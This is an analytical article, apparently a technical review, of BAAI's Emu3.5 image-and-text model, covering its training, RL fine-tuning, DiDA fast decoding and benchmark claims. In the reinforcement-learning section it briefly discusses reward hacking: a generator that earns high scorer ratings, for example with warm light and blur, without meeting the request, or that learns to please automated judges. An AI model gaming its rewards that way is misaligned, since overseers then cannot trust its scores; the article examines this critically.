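The estimate could be too high or too low. Leaving the embedding tables out of N, as Wu and colleagues do, would lower it to 2.6 × 10²⁴. But the formula also ignores the computation needed to compare each token with all earlier ones, which grows with the length of the sequence. For a model of Emu3.5's shape, this could add up to 50% if every sequence used the full context. Both figures exclude the computation Alibaba had already used for Qwen3, so they understate the total for the finished model.

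### What the loss curves show

BAAI published loss curves for the first stage. The training loss, which BAAI measured on the data the model was learning from, fell smoothly. The loss also fell on nine validation sets, which are collections of examples that BAAI kept out of training:

- Three came from the same sources as the pre-training data. They covered drawing from captions, captioning images, and interleaved video.
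- Three came from ISG-Bench, OpenING and MMIE, public benchmarks for answers that mix text and images. BAAI joined each question to its reference answer and measured how well the model predicted the result.
- Three came from an early version of the fine-tuning data, and covered illustrated stories, illustrated instructions and moving through a scene.

This is good evidence that the training worked. In a long run, the loss can jump and not recover, or the model can get better at one kind of data and worse at another. Neither seems to have happened here, even though the training mixed four kinds of data and the codebook of visual tokens was entirely new to Qwen3.

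The curves also make simple memorization an unlikely explanation. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, notes that training loss is a practical substitute for the loss on new data when a model rarely sees the same example twice. If the estimates above are right, this was true of most of Emu3.5's videos and text. The model may have seen the image-text pairs several times, so validation loss is the better guide for them, and it fell too.

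BAAI interprets the falling loss on unfamiliar data as a sign of "progressively stronger generalization". The three public benchmarks offer the strongest support for this, since other groups designed them. The sets from the fine-tuning data are weaker evidence, because BAAI cut the videos for its illustrated stories into scenes and transcribed them in much the same way as the pre-training videos, so the model had already trained on similar material.

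It is harder to say what abilities the lower loss represents, because almost any successful training would have reduced the loss a great deal. A model that guesses at random among 131,072 visual tokens has a loss of about 11.8 per token, and Emu3.5 probably started near or above that level on pictures because Qwen3 had never seen these tokens.

Most of the loss on interleaved video also comes from visual tokens, which Emu3.5 predicts row by row. Halfway through a frame, the model can already use the upper half, which often helps it predict the next patch more than the earlier frames do. The loss can therefore fall substantially because the model has become better at completing pictures, even if it has learned little about how scenes change. Shuffling the earlier frames and measuring the loss on the final frame again could separate these two effects. The model would have the same pictures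 to copy from, so any increase in loss would show how much it relied on their order. *Emu3.5* does not report such a test.

### Fine-tuning

Pre-training teaches a model to continue a document but gives it little training in following instructions. To address this, BAAI used supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller collection of requests with good answers, and trained on all tasks together.

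| Task | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| General tasks (making images from text, answering in text, questions about images) | 29.7 |
| Any-to-image | 56.2 |
| Visual narrative (illustrated stories) | 10.1 |
| Visual guidance (illustrated instructions) | 22.5 |
| World exploration (moving through a scene) | 17.5 |
| Embodied manipulation (steps of a robot's task) | 14.1 |

The amounts add up to 150.1 billion tokens. In its description of the training pipeline, BAAI writes "150 billion samples", which is almost certainly a slip, since the training settings allow for about 151 billion tokens in total. BAAI ran 3,000 steps of 1,024 sequences with up to 16,384 tokens each, then another 3,000 steps with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. The general tasks, which have the largest sample counts BAAI gives, contain fewer than 20 million samples.

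In the first round, most tasks that mix text and images used a resolution of 512 pixels, and visual tokens had the same weight as text tokens. The second round used 720 pixels for these tasks and 1,024 for X2I. BAAI also returned to half weight for visual tokens because there were now so many more of them.

BAAI used other models for much of the data preparation. For the illustrated stories, Qwen2.5-VL captioned the individual frames. Qwen3 then used the captions and transcript to mark where one story ended and the next began, and to check that each had a proper beginning, development and conclusion. BAAI took this approach because existing models had trouble processing many images and texts at once. For the instructions, Qwen2.5-VL scored each sample for clarity and for how well the pictures matched the steps, and BAAI used the scores to help select 960,000 samples.

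BAAI also added written reasoning (chain of thought) to the instruction data. A "global" plan at the start describes the whole sequence, and shorter notes describe what each picture should show. The plan is supposed to keep a long answer consistent with its goal. This seems a sensible use of a context that holds few images, because a paragraph of text takes far fewer tokens than another picture.

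The robot data contains 973,000 samples, of which 920,000 come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many kinds of robots. Software picked out frames in which the robot moved a lot or its gripper opened or closed, and Qwen2.5-VL merged these into steps and described each step. Human labelers divided up the recordings in a smaller set that BAAI made itself. Some training sequences start partway through a task so that the model learns to continue from any point.

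BAAI argues that training on all the tasks together improves performance across them, and that skill at generating and editing single images carries over to stories and instructions. This is plausible, because the same transformer generates all the images. But BAAI doesn't report the comparison needed to demonstrate it, between a model trained only on stories and the one trained on all the tasks.

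### Reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a score for each, called a reward. BAAI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Emu3.5 made eight attempts at each prompt. In the usual form of GRPO, the software compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average of its group:

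Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the eight rewards vary. If eight pictures receive 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 points, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so the best picture gets an A of +1.6 and the worst gets −1.6. Training then makes the tokens of the best picture more likely and those of the worst less likely, while the two average pictures have no effect. If all eight pictures received the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

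The rewards came from automatic scorers. For every task, CLIP measured how similar the image was to its text, a vision-language model checked whether the image matched the request, and another network rated the image's beauty. Other scorers applied only to particular tasks. Text recognition software checked the words and layout when the prompt asked for writing in the picture, face recognition was used for edits that had to preserve a person's identity, and a vision-language model checked stories for consistency. BAAI converted each reward to a scale from 1 to 10 before combining them, to keep scorers with large numbers from dominating.

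BAAI selected about 10,000 prompts for each task and added 1,000 samples of human feedback. The model trained on the whole set once. BAAI then ran a separate training round for single images, with 58,000 editing instructions and 50,000 prompts for new images. This round probably produced the specialized version for single images.

During the joint training, the average reward rose steadily from about 4.5 to over 7.1. BAAI takes this as evidence that the model can improve on many goals at once, and writes that the mixture of rewards "naturally avoids hacking into a single reward". Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. An image generator might add warm light and blurred backgrounds to every image because a beauty scorer gives such images higher scores.

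Combining rewards probably helps, because an image that scores well on beauty but doesn't match the request will lose points elsewhere. The protection is weaker when several scorers miss the same flaws, and CLIP and vision-language models may well do so for some flaws because they learned from similar images and captions. Averaging can also hide a decline in one reward when the others rise.

The reward curve can't show whether the model improved or learned to exploit the reward, because it would rise in either case. GRPO directly increases the chance of high-scoring answers, so a rising reward mainly shows that the optimization worked. The reward level of 7.1 means little outside BAAI's own scale. Emu3 shows that a gain on one measure can come with a loss on another, since training it on human preferences pleased people but slightly lowered its GenEval score.

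BAAI's published results for Emu3.5 come almost entirely from the model after reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much that step contributed or whether it made anything worse. The most useful evidence would be for people to compare the model's outputs from before and after the step.

### A "third scaling paradigm"?

BAAI has promoted Emu3.5 as opening a "third scaling paradigm", presumably after training language models on more text and then improving them through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In the interview that Geopolitechs published, Huang made the related argument that scaling laws are not reaching their limits, because only language data is running out and Emu3.5 suggests that the same laws hold for the physical world.

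A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Wu and colleagues use this common form:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^β

C is the amount of computation, E is a level that the loss approaches but never falls below, and C₀ and β determine how quickly it gets there. Estimating E, C₀ and β takes many training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), an influential study, used models with between 70 million and more than 10 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. A law that fits such runs can predict how much a larger run would lower the loss.

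BAAI published one training run at one model size and did not fit a formula to it. It writes that the validation loss keeps falling "as pre-training compute scales up", but within a single run this means only that the model kept improving as training continued. The same is true of nearly every successful run, including those of models that later turned out to scale badly.

The last part of Emu3.5's curve is also little guide to what another 10 trillion tokens would have done, because BAAI used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that part of the improvement under such a schedule comes from the falling learning rate itself. By the end, the rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump.

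Comparing Emu3 with Emu3.5 does not show why the newer model produces better images. Emu3.5 has about four times as many parameters, but BAAI also changed the tokenizer and the data, started from Qwen3 and added a much larger program of reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could account for much of the improvement. An ablation, in which researchers change or remove one ingredient and train again, would help to separate their effects. The most relevant one would replace the interleaved video with an equal number of tokens from ordinary image-text pairs, since BAAI credits the video for the improvement on all nine validation sets. *Emu3.5* contains no ablation of the training data, and outside researchers can't easily run one because BAAI's model page offers the weights and the code for using the model, but not the training data or training code.

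There are still reasons to take the idea seriously. BAAI showed that a model can train stably on nearly eight trillion tokens of interleaved video, which is a precondition for training on more. If the estimate above is right, the model trained on most of these videos only about once, so BAAI was not yet short of data. Other groups have since fitted scaling laws to models trained on text and images together, and *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that vision needs far more data than language. That would make video a natural source of more data, although these laws come from models that process images differently from Emu3.5.

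The training record supports the claim that BAAI's method works at this scale, but not yet the claim of a new scaling paradigm. For that, BAAI would have to show that larger versions improve by a predictable amount. A larger Emu with the same design would be the obvious test, but BAAI has not released one. In June 2026, Wang Zhongyuan told 董 that BAAI's work on robots and their practical needs had made it increasingly clear that nobody had fully solved the core problem of a foundation model for the physical world.

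## A controlled comparison of two ways to generate images

In BAAI's basic code, Emu3.5 takes 512 seconds to generate one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), a short round of extra training, cuts this to 22 seconds by teaching the model to produce all the tokens of an image in parallel. BAAI tested the old and new methods on the same pre-trained model, so the result is easier to interpret than a comparison between Emu3 and Emu3.5, where almost everything changed.

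### Why images take so long

An image of that size has 4,096 visual tokens, and the transformer normally predicts them one after another. This takes as many steps as writing about 3,000 words of English. The steps can't overlap, because each token depends on the one before it.

Each step also leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused. To predict a single token, the chip has to read all 34.1 billion parameters (about 68 gigabytes) from memory, along with the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, and this takes much longer than the arithmetic. While developing a different fast decoder at Xiaomi, Qu, Chen and colleagues (*ScanAR*, 2026) found that a step on Emu3.5 took about 61 milliseconds for one token and about 74 for a row of 32. A method that predicts many tokens per step can therefore save a lot of time, as long as it doesn't need too many steps.

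### How DiDA retrains the model

BAAI applies DiDA after reinforcement learning, as the last stage of training. The method comes from discrete diffusion, in which a network learns to restore a sequence after noise has replaced some of its tokens. *D5P4* (2026) describes how two language models, MDLM and LLaDA, generate text this way. Every position starts as a blank "mask" token, and after each step a rule determines which predictions to keep and which positions to mask again. Other discrete diffusion models use random tokens instead of masks. BAAI does not specify which kind of noise DiDA uses.

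For training, BAAI adds a noisy copy of each image to the sequence. For example, a sequence of two text tokens (T1 and T2) followed by an image of four clean tokens (C1 to C4) gains four noisy tokens (N1 to N4). Each row below shows which tokens the token on the left can use.

| | T1 | T2 | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | ✓ | | | | | | | | | |
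| T2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | | |
| N1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| N2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| N3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| N4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| C1 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | | | |
| C2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| C3 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| C4 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The noisy tokens can use the text and one another in both directions, so the top of the picture can depend on the bottom. They can't use the clean copy of their own image, because that would give away the answer. Tokens in the text and the clean image can use only the tokens before them, as usual.

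If another sentence and a second picture followed, their tokens would use the clean copy, C1 to C4, rather than the noise. The model can therefore be trained on every picture of an illustrated story in one pass.

For a sequence of 32,768 tokens, a full table like the one above would have more than a billion cells. BAAI avoided storing it by using FlexAttention, a tool that describes the pattern in blocks. When Qu and colleagues trained their own decoder with a stored table, they ran out of memory at about 8,000 tokens. With FlexAttention, each training step took only 5% longer than in ordinary training.

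*Emu3.5* reports that DiDA needed only "a few billions tokens". Three billion would be about 0.02% of the roughly 13 trillion tokens used in pre-training. Some of DiDA's tokens came from the fine-tuning data and some from the model's own outputs, a technique called self-distillation. Training on its own pictures probably helps explain why so little training was enough, since the model mostly had to learn a new way of producing images it could already make. The token count leaves out the computation used to generate those pictures, presumably by the slow method.

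### How the adapted model generates an image

The adapted model still writes text one token at a time. When it reaches an image, the software fills the whole grid with noise, and the transformer predicts all 4,096 tokens at once. The transformer repeats the prediction over several steps, each starting from the previous result. When the image is finished, the model returns to writing text.

A single step would not be enough, because the model would choose the tokens independently. Suppose a prompt asks for a parked car, and red and blue are equally likely. A model that works token by token might make the first patch of the car red and then continue in red, because it uses

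p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁)

for two neighbouring patches. A single parallel step uses p(x₁) · p(x₂) instead, and the two patches would end up in different colors half the time. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) describes the same weakness in language models that use diffusion. Further steps reduce the problem, since each patch can then take account of the current guesses for all the others.

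More steps also take more time. *UNIFUSION* (2026) reports a similar conversion of GPT-2, a small language model, and measures how quickly it generates 512 tokens. The converted model was 17 times as fast as the original with 16 steps, about four times as fast with 64, and almost no faster with 256.

BAAI's account of DiDA does not give the number of steps, but the timing allows a rough estimate. At two operations per parameter per token, one step over 4,096 tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or twice that with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model both with and without the prompt. In 22 seconds, a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could complete about 30 steps without guidance or 15 with it. The number would be higher if BAAI used several chips.

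If this is right, DiDA does at least 15 times as much arithmetic per image as the slow method, which processes each token only once. DiDA is still faster because it uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A busy server can also use that capacity by generating images for many people at once, so DiDA's advantage would probably be smaller there than in a test that generates one image at a time.

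Switching between text and images also requires special software, so BAAI built a hybrid inference framework within FlagScale, its system for training and running large models. A scheduler tracks whether the model is writing text or generating an image, and reserves memory for the next phase. The framework also stores numbers in 8 bits (FP8) and handles several requests at once. BAAI reports that these measures together made generation at least 50% faster on four devices.

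### The speed and quality test

BAAI timed both methods on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, first in plain code and then in FlagScale. It also compared their scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, the two tests of prompt-following used for Emu3, and on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing.

| | One token at a time | DiDA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 512 s | 22 s |
| FlagScale | 120 s | 10 s |
| GenEval (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
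| DPG-Bench (0 to 100) | 88.26 | 87.46 |
| GEdit-Bench (0 to 10) | 7.59 | 7.56 |

DiDA was about 23 times as fast in plain code (512 / 22) and 12 times as fast in FlagScale (120 / 10). BAAI's headline figure of "about 20×" is close to the plain-code result, but the 12-fold figure is more relevant to anyone who would use efficient software anyway. FlagScale helped the slower method more, probably because thousands of tiny steps lose more time to overhead than a few large ones. The 12-fold figure is still somewhat uncertain, because BAAI doesn't state whether both methods used the same number of chips and 8-bit numbers.

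The gain is also smaller for answers with a lot of text. At FlagScale's speeds, an illustrated guide with five full-size pictures and 1,000 text tokens would be ready about eight times as fast with DiDA. The text takes about 29 seconds with either method, while the pictures take 600 seconds when generated one token at a time and 50 seconds with DiDA. Written reasoning before each picture would reduce the gain further.

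The test also included Emu3, which took 260 seconds in plain code and 68 in FlagScale to generate an image of 720 by 720 pixels. Emu3.5 needs 2,025 tokens for an image of that size, a quarter as many as Emu3. At the speeds BAAI measured, generating them without DiDA would take about 253 seconds in plain code and 59 in FlagScale. The new tokenizer therefore did little more than offset the slowdown from a transformer four times as large, and almost all of the improvement in speed between the two generations comes from DiDA.

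BAAI writes that DiDA works "without sacrificing performance". This is nearly right for these tests, as two of the three scores fell, but by less than 1%. The results are strong evidence that Emu3.5 can generate images that match their prompts without generating them in strict order. Both versions have the same tokenizer, size and pre-training, so none of these can explain the results.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because only the DiDA version had extra training. When Qu and colleagues trained Emu3.5 on about 80 million tokens of new data without changing how it generated images, its GenEval score rose from 80.5 to 82.0 out of 100. Extra training might similarly have hidden part of the loss in image quality from switching to DiDA. The risk is smaller if most of DiDA's training data came from the model's own outputs, but BAAI doesn't give the proportions. The best control would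 be a version of Emu3.5 trained on the same data but still generating one token at a time.

The three benchmarks also omit some of the cases where parallel generation is most likely to fail. BAAI promotes Emu3.5's ability to put long passages of text into images, where a single wrong patch can spoil a letter, but it published no text-rendering scores for DiDA. It also did not test DiDA on illustrated stories or instructions. An error in an early picture could affect every later one, so a loss too small to notice in single images might grow. There are no human ratings of the two versions, and no scores to support BAAI's statement that the model writes text as well as before.

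### Whether others can reproduce it

BAAI had not released the DiDA weights by August 2026, nine months after the launch of Emu3.5. On the *Emu3.5* model page, BAAI described both available models as working without DiDA, warned that an image "may take several minutes", and told readers to "stay tuned" for the faster version. BAAI's paper describes DiDA as part of its open release, but outside groups can't check the 10-second figure without the weights. BAAI also launched web and mobile apps in November 2025, but does not say on the model page whether they use DiDA.

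Users have one official way to make the model faster. In November 2025, BAAI released code for vLLM, a popular open program for running language models, and reported that it made generation four to five times as fast. FlagScale sped up the slow method by about the same amount, which suggests that a full-size image would take roughly two minutes with vLLM. An outside toolkit runs the model with vLLM on two A100 chips by default, according to its *Emu3.5* page.

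Independent timings broadly support BAAI's figures for the slow method. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAR*, ran the released image model on one Nvidia H20 chip at 512 by 512 pixels, which requires a quarter as many tokens as BAAI's test. It took 104 to 189 seconds, depending on the software. A quarter of BAAI's 512 seconds is 128, which falls within that range. Qu and colleagues needed 65 seconds with their own code and a version of the H20 with more memory. The slow method's time can vary almost threefold with the setup, so any claimed speed-up depends heavily on which time is the baseline.

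The closest thing to an outside test of DiDA had less encouraging results on quality. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion-style version of Emu3.5, using a method called block diffusion, to compare with a fast decoder they had developed. The block diffusion version scored 74.2 on GenEval, compared with 80.5 for the original. The largest drop, from 70 to 58, was in giving each object the right color, which requires distant patches to agree. Qu and colleagues timed a model with this kind of conversion at 6.2 seconds per image, about ten times as fast as the original in the same comparison.

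Zhou and colleagues argue that switching to a diffusion objective disrupts what the model learned in pre-training. Their result shows that the conversion can do real damage, but it doesn't contradict BAAI's scores. They trained on 80 million tokens, at least 25 times fewer than BAAI, and took their images from public datasets rather than from Emu3.5. They also had less reason to perfect a rival method than their own. The results most likely differ because DiDA needs more training, or better-matched data, than they gave it. The roughly tenfold speed-up seems plausible either way, but the claim of almost no loss in quality still rests on BAAI's own tests.

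### How close DiDA comes to diffusion

BAAI writes that DiDA is as fast as diffusion models that use quick sampling methods, but its speed table contains only Emu models. *EmoFeedback²* (2025) reports that on a single H20, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large took 4 seconds per image, FLUX 17 and Qwen-Image 65. DiDA's 10 seconds falls within this range, although the chips and image sizes may differ. If BAAI used four chips for its 10-second figure, the total would be 40 chip-seconds, closer to the slow end. Diffusion models are also getting faster, and *LLaDA-Image* presents a "Turbo" version that needs only two to four steps.

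With DiDA, Emu3.5 generates images in much the same way as the diffusion models that Emu3 was meant to replace. But unlike Stable Diffusion, it works with discrete tokens and uses one transformer for both text and images. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) uses discrete diffusion for every kind of output, including text and speech, whereas Emu3.5 learned nearly everything by next-token prediction and was adapted to diffusion at the end of training.

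DiDA therefore weakens the case for generating images by next-token prediction, but not the case for training a model that way. A year after presenting diffusion as unnecessary, BAAI used it to make its model fast enough for practical use.

The test also bears on Huang's argument that diffusion neglects relations between the things in a picture. GenEval checks some of these relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another, and DiDA's overall score did not fall. Generating by diffusion does not seem to lose such relations, at least in a model that has already learned them. Next-token prediction might still be the better way to learn them. To find out, BAAI would have to pre-train two models on the same data, one with each method.

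## Image generation and editing benchmarks

BAAI tested Emu3.5 on eleven public benchmarks for generating and editing images. Each has a fixed set of prompts, which in the editing tests come with one or more pictures. Software scores the images the model produces, and the model's score is the average. Emu3.5 did far better than Emu3 and about as well as the best image models of October 2025. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken it on editing and on long passages of text.

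### How software scores a picture

GenEval uses short prompts, such as a request for a red apple to the left of a blue cup. A detection program finds and counts the objects, CLIP checks their colors, and geometric rules check their positions. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the test, reported that the software agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and that the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. DPG-Bench uses about a thousand much longer prompts that each specify many details.

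Tests of writing inside images use text-recognition software to read the finished picture and compare the result with the words in the prompt. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes two such tests. CVTG-2K has 2,000 prompts for images such as posters and book covers, each with two to five separate pieces of text. LongText-Bench has 320 prompts in English and Chinese, the longest with 50 English words or more than 60 Chinese characters.

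Editing is harder to check with fixed rules, so a GPT model looks at the result and grades it. On ImgEdit, GPT-4.1 gives 737 edits up to five points each. On GEdit-Bench, GPT-4o gives 606 edits two grades out of ten, one for following the instruction (semantic consistency, SC) and one for looking natural (perceptual quality, PQ). The overall score is the average over all n edits of the geometric mean of the two grades:

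O = (1/n) Σ √(SCᵢ × PQᵢ)

An edit graded 9 and 4 therefore gets 6 points rather than 6.5, and an edit that completely ignores the instruction gets 0, however good it looks. This can change the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 averaged higher than Emu3.5 on both SC (8.15 against 8.11) and PQ (7.86 against 7.70) but had a lower overall score (7.54 against 7.59), presumably because more of its edits did well on one grade and badly on the other.

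### The gain over Emu3

Emu3.5 scored 0.86 on GenEval and 88.26 on DPG-Bench, up from Emu3's 0.66 and 80.60.

An outside test supports the GenEval result but not the DPG-Bench one. *TorchUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both models through the same software. On GenEval, Emu3.5 scored 81.8 out of 100 and Emu3 only 45.8. Emu3 probably scored lower than in BAAI's own test because BAAI had expanded the prompts. Emu3.5's score is close to the 80.5 that Zhou and colleagues measured at a lower resolution, so about 0.8 may be more typical of the released model than BAAI's 0.86.

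On DPG-Bench, however, Emu3.5 scored 72.5 in the outside test, lower than Emu3's 80.3 and almost 16 points below the 88.26 BAAI reported. A problem with the test setup seems more likely than a real decline, since two other models, BLIP3-o and Ovis-U1, show the same odd pattern in that test, scoring above 81 on GenEval but only about 62 on DPG-Bench. Still, nobody outside BAAI appears to have confirmed its figure.

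GenEval also has trouble measuring good models. *EPIC* (2026) describes the test as largely saturated and reports an audit of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong, of which GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be right. *i1* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on one popular dataset, BLIP3o-60K, raises GenEval scores significantly but not scores on other benchmarks. The improvement over Emu3 is too large for these problems to explain, but differences of a few points between recent models mean little.

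### BAAI's comparison with its rivals

The table below shows the main results in *Emu3.5* from October 2025. Nano Banana is the popular name of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

| Test | Emu3.5 | Best rival | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.912 | 0.857 (GPT-Image-1) | 0.736 |
| LongText-Bench, average | 0.952 | 0.944 (Qwen-Image) | 0.598 |
| OneIG, English | 0.564 | 0.550 (Nano Banana) | 0.550 |
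| OneIG, Chinese | 0.529 | 0.548 (Qwen-Image) | 0.405 (corrected) |
| ImgEdit (0 to 5) | 4.41 | 4.35 (Qwen-Image-Edit-2509) | 4.28 |
| GEdit-Bench, English (0 to 10) | 7.59 | 7.56 (Qwen-Image-Edit) | 7.10 |
| OmniContext (0 to 10) | 8.82 | 8.80 (GPT-4o) | 7.84 |
| ICE-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.637 | 0.631 (Nano Banana) | 0.631 |

Emu3.5's clearest lead was in rendering English text. On CVTG-2K, its word accuracy stayed at about 91% whether the image contained two pieces of text or five, while Nano Banana's fell from 80% to 70%. On the hardest prompts of LeX-Bench, another test of English text, Emu3.5 reproduced 87% of the words, while the next best model, Seedream 3.0, reproduced 77%. Emu3.5 also had the best English score on LongText-Bench (0.976), but Qwen-Image did better in Chinese (0.946 against 0.928).

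Emu3.5 can score this well even though its tokenizer makes most small print illegible, because posters and book covers usually have large letters, which the tokenizer preserves much better. During reinforcement learning, BAAI also rewarded the model when text recognition software could read its writing, which is nearly what the benchmarks measure. This is a legitimate way to improve a useful skill, though it may favor lettering that is easy for software to read.

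OneIG covers a wider range of abilities. Its overall score is the average of five parts: alignment with the prompt, text, reasoning, style and diversity. In English, Emu3.5 came first because of its nearly perfect text score of 0.994. On the other four parts, it averaged 0.456, slightly below Nano Banana's 0.464.

Emu3.5 did well in the editing tests by scoring consistently. On ImgEdit, it had the best score in only one of nine categories, replacing objects. GPT-Image-1 led in four but scored only 2.90 for extracting an object from its background, compared with 3.96 for Emu3.5.

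OmniContext tests subject-driven generation, in which a model places particular people or objects from input images in a new picture. Emu3.5 and GPT-4o were almost tied overall, but GPT-4o did better with people and Emu3.5 with objects.

### Where Emu3.5 did not lead

Emu3.5 came second to Qwen-Image on OneIG in Chinese, and its low diversity score accounts for the whole difference. This score, which measures how much a model varies its images for the same prompt, was 0.166 for Emu3.5 and 0.279 for Qwen-Image. Emu3.5 averaged slightly higher on the other four parts, with 0.620 against 0.615. In English, it tied with GPT-Image-1 for the lowest diversity score of all fifteen models.

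A low diversity score isn't always bad, since Janus-Pro, one of the weakest models overall, had the highest diversity in both languages. But it matters to someone who wants several distinct versions of a picture. Reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring kinds of image and may be part of the cause, but BAAI did not publish diversity scores from before that step.

BAAI's table for the Chinese test also contains an error. It lists Nano Banana's overall score as 0.337, but the five component scores (0.825, 0.276, 0.298, 0.427 and 0.198) average 0.405. HiDream-I1-Full also has an overall score of 0.337, which matches its components, so someone probably copied that number into the wrong row. The correction does not affect Nano Banana's ranking against Emu3.5.

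ICE-Bench shows more specific weaknesses. It has 6,538 samples covering 31 tasks, and open models and similarity measures do the scoring instead of GPT. BAAI compared four models and acknowledged that Emu3.5 had trouble with three tasks:

- When generating a picture of a person from a reference photo of their face, it scored 0.573, against 0.617 for Nano Banana.
- When copying the style of a reference image, it scored 0.522, against 0.596 for Nano Banana and 0.603 for an earlier preview version of it.
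- When swapping faces, it scored 0.528, the lowest of the four. Nano Banana scored 0.595.

Emu3.5 also came last on ICE-Bench's only task that generates an image from text alone, though by just 0.006. It offset these results with better ones on other tasks, such as following a given pose, outline or depth map.

The problems with faces are consistent with the tokenizer's poor reconstruction of them. If the tokens lack the details that make a face recognizable, the transformer can't copy those details into a new picture.

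### How much the narrow margins mean

By a rough calculation, Emu3.5's leads in the editing scores are either close to the random error or well below it. If the grades for single edits on ImgEdit typically differ from the average by about one point, the average of 737 grades has a random error of 1/√737, or about 0.04. The error in the difference between two models is then about 0.05, nearly as large as Emu3.5's lead of 0.06. This error would be somewhat smaller in practice because both models receive the same prompts. For GEdit-Bench and OmniContext, if the grades differ from the average by about two points, the errors in the difference are 0.11 and 0.14, several times larger than the leads of 0.03 and 0.02.

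Image models also produce different pictures each time they run. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measured this effect on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. With one image per prompt, chance alone changed the score by about 1.3 points out of 100 for one model and 2.4 for another. BAAI did not publish repeated runs or error ranges.

Scores for the same model can differ even more between laboratories. On ImgEdit, Google's newer Nano Banana Pro scored 4.37 in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) and 4.46 in *WeLM-Image*, a larger gap than the one between Emu3.5 and its closest rival. On LongText-Bench, Tencent measured 0.934 for Qwen-Image and BAAI reported 0.944, a difference of 0.010, which is larger than Emu3.5's lead of 0.008 on that test.

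A GPT model's judgment can also differ from a person's. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports the highest ImgEdit score in its comparison for one of its own models, but warns against reading much into it, because vision-language models miss fine details and their scores do not fully match human preferences. The warning deserves some weight because it applies to the team's own top result. Emu3.5 also trained on rewards from a vision-language model, which may have taught it to produce the kind of image that such judges prefer.

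Luo and colleagues repeated the two editing tests with a different judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Emu3.5 came first on both, with 4.24 on ImgEdit and 7.56 on GEdit-Bench. This suggests that its editing results don't depend on having GPT as the judge. But the comparison included only four other models, none among Emu3.5's closest rivals, and a smaller version of the same Qwen model had been used to prepare Emu3.5's training data.

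Emu3.5's overall GEdit-Bench score also looks odd because it equals √(7.64 × 7.48), the geometric mean of its two average grades. The benchmark's formula would give this result only if the two grades were in the same proportion for every edit. The other four models scored between 0.16 and 0.56 below the geometric mean of their average grades. Luo and colleagues may therefore have calculated Emu3.5's score differently, in which case its lead over second-placed DeepGen (7.33) could shrink or disappear.

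The CVTG-2K result is much more secure. Emu3.5's lead of more than five percentage points over 2,000 prompts is too large to be chance.

### Did Emu3.5 surpass Nano Banana?

*Emu3.5* calls the model "comparable" to Nano Banana in image generation and editing in its abstract, and BAAI's model page says it "matches" Nano Banana. For single images, BAAI claims superiority only in text rendering. It makes a separate claim about answers that mix text and images. Some press coverage went further than BAAI and presented Emu3.5 as surpassing Nano Banana.

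BAAI's numbers partly support the stronger wording, since Emu3.5 had the higher overall score on all eight tests in the table above. The claim is justified for text rendering, where Emu3.5 scored 0.928 on long Chinese text and Nano Banana scored only 0.326. It is also well supported for subject-driven generation, where Emu3.5 led in all eight categories of OmniContext, by almost a full point on average.

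Emu3.5 and Nano Banana are comparable in general image quality. On GEdit-Bench, Nano Banana's edits looked more natural (7.96 against 7.70), but Emu3.5 followed the instructions more closely. Nano Banana was also better at working from a reference face or style, though the two models differed very little overall on ICE-Bench.

Automatic tests may also underrate Nano Banana. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), Kamath and colleagues found in 2025 that people judged 96.7% of its GenEval images correct, while the software accepted only 82.1%. Emu3.5's score of 0.86 is higher than Nano Banana's software score, but it is weak evidence of which model people would judge better at following prompts. A blind human vote would be the most direct test, but BAAI did not publish a human comparison of the two models' single images.

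### The missing scores for image understanding

*Emu3.5* reports no scores on visual question-answering benchmarks, although BAAI had reported twelve for Emu3 and included questions about images in the new model's training data.

Luo and colleagues ran such tests on both models, and Emu3.5 did worse than Emu3 on seven of eight measures. The table shows some of the results, along with those of Bagel, the strongest model in the comparison.

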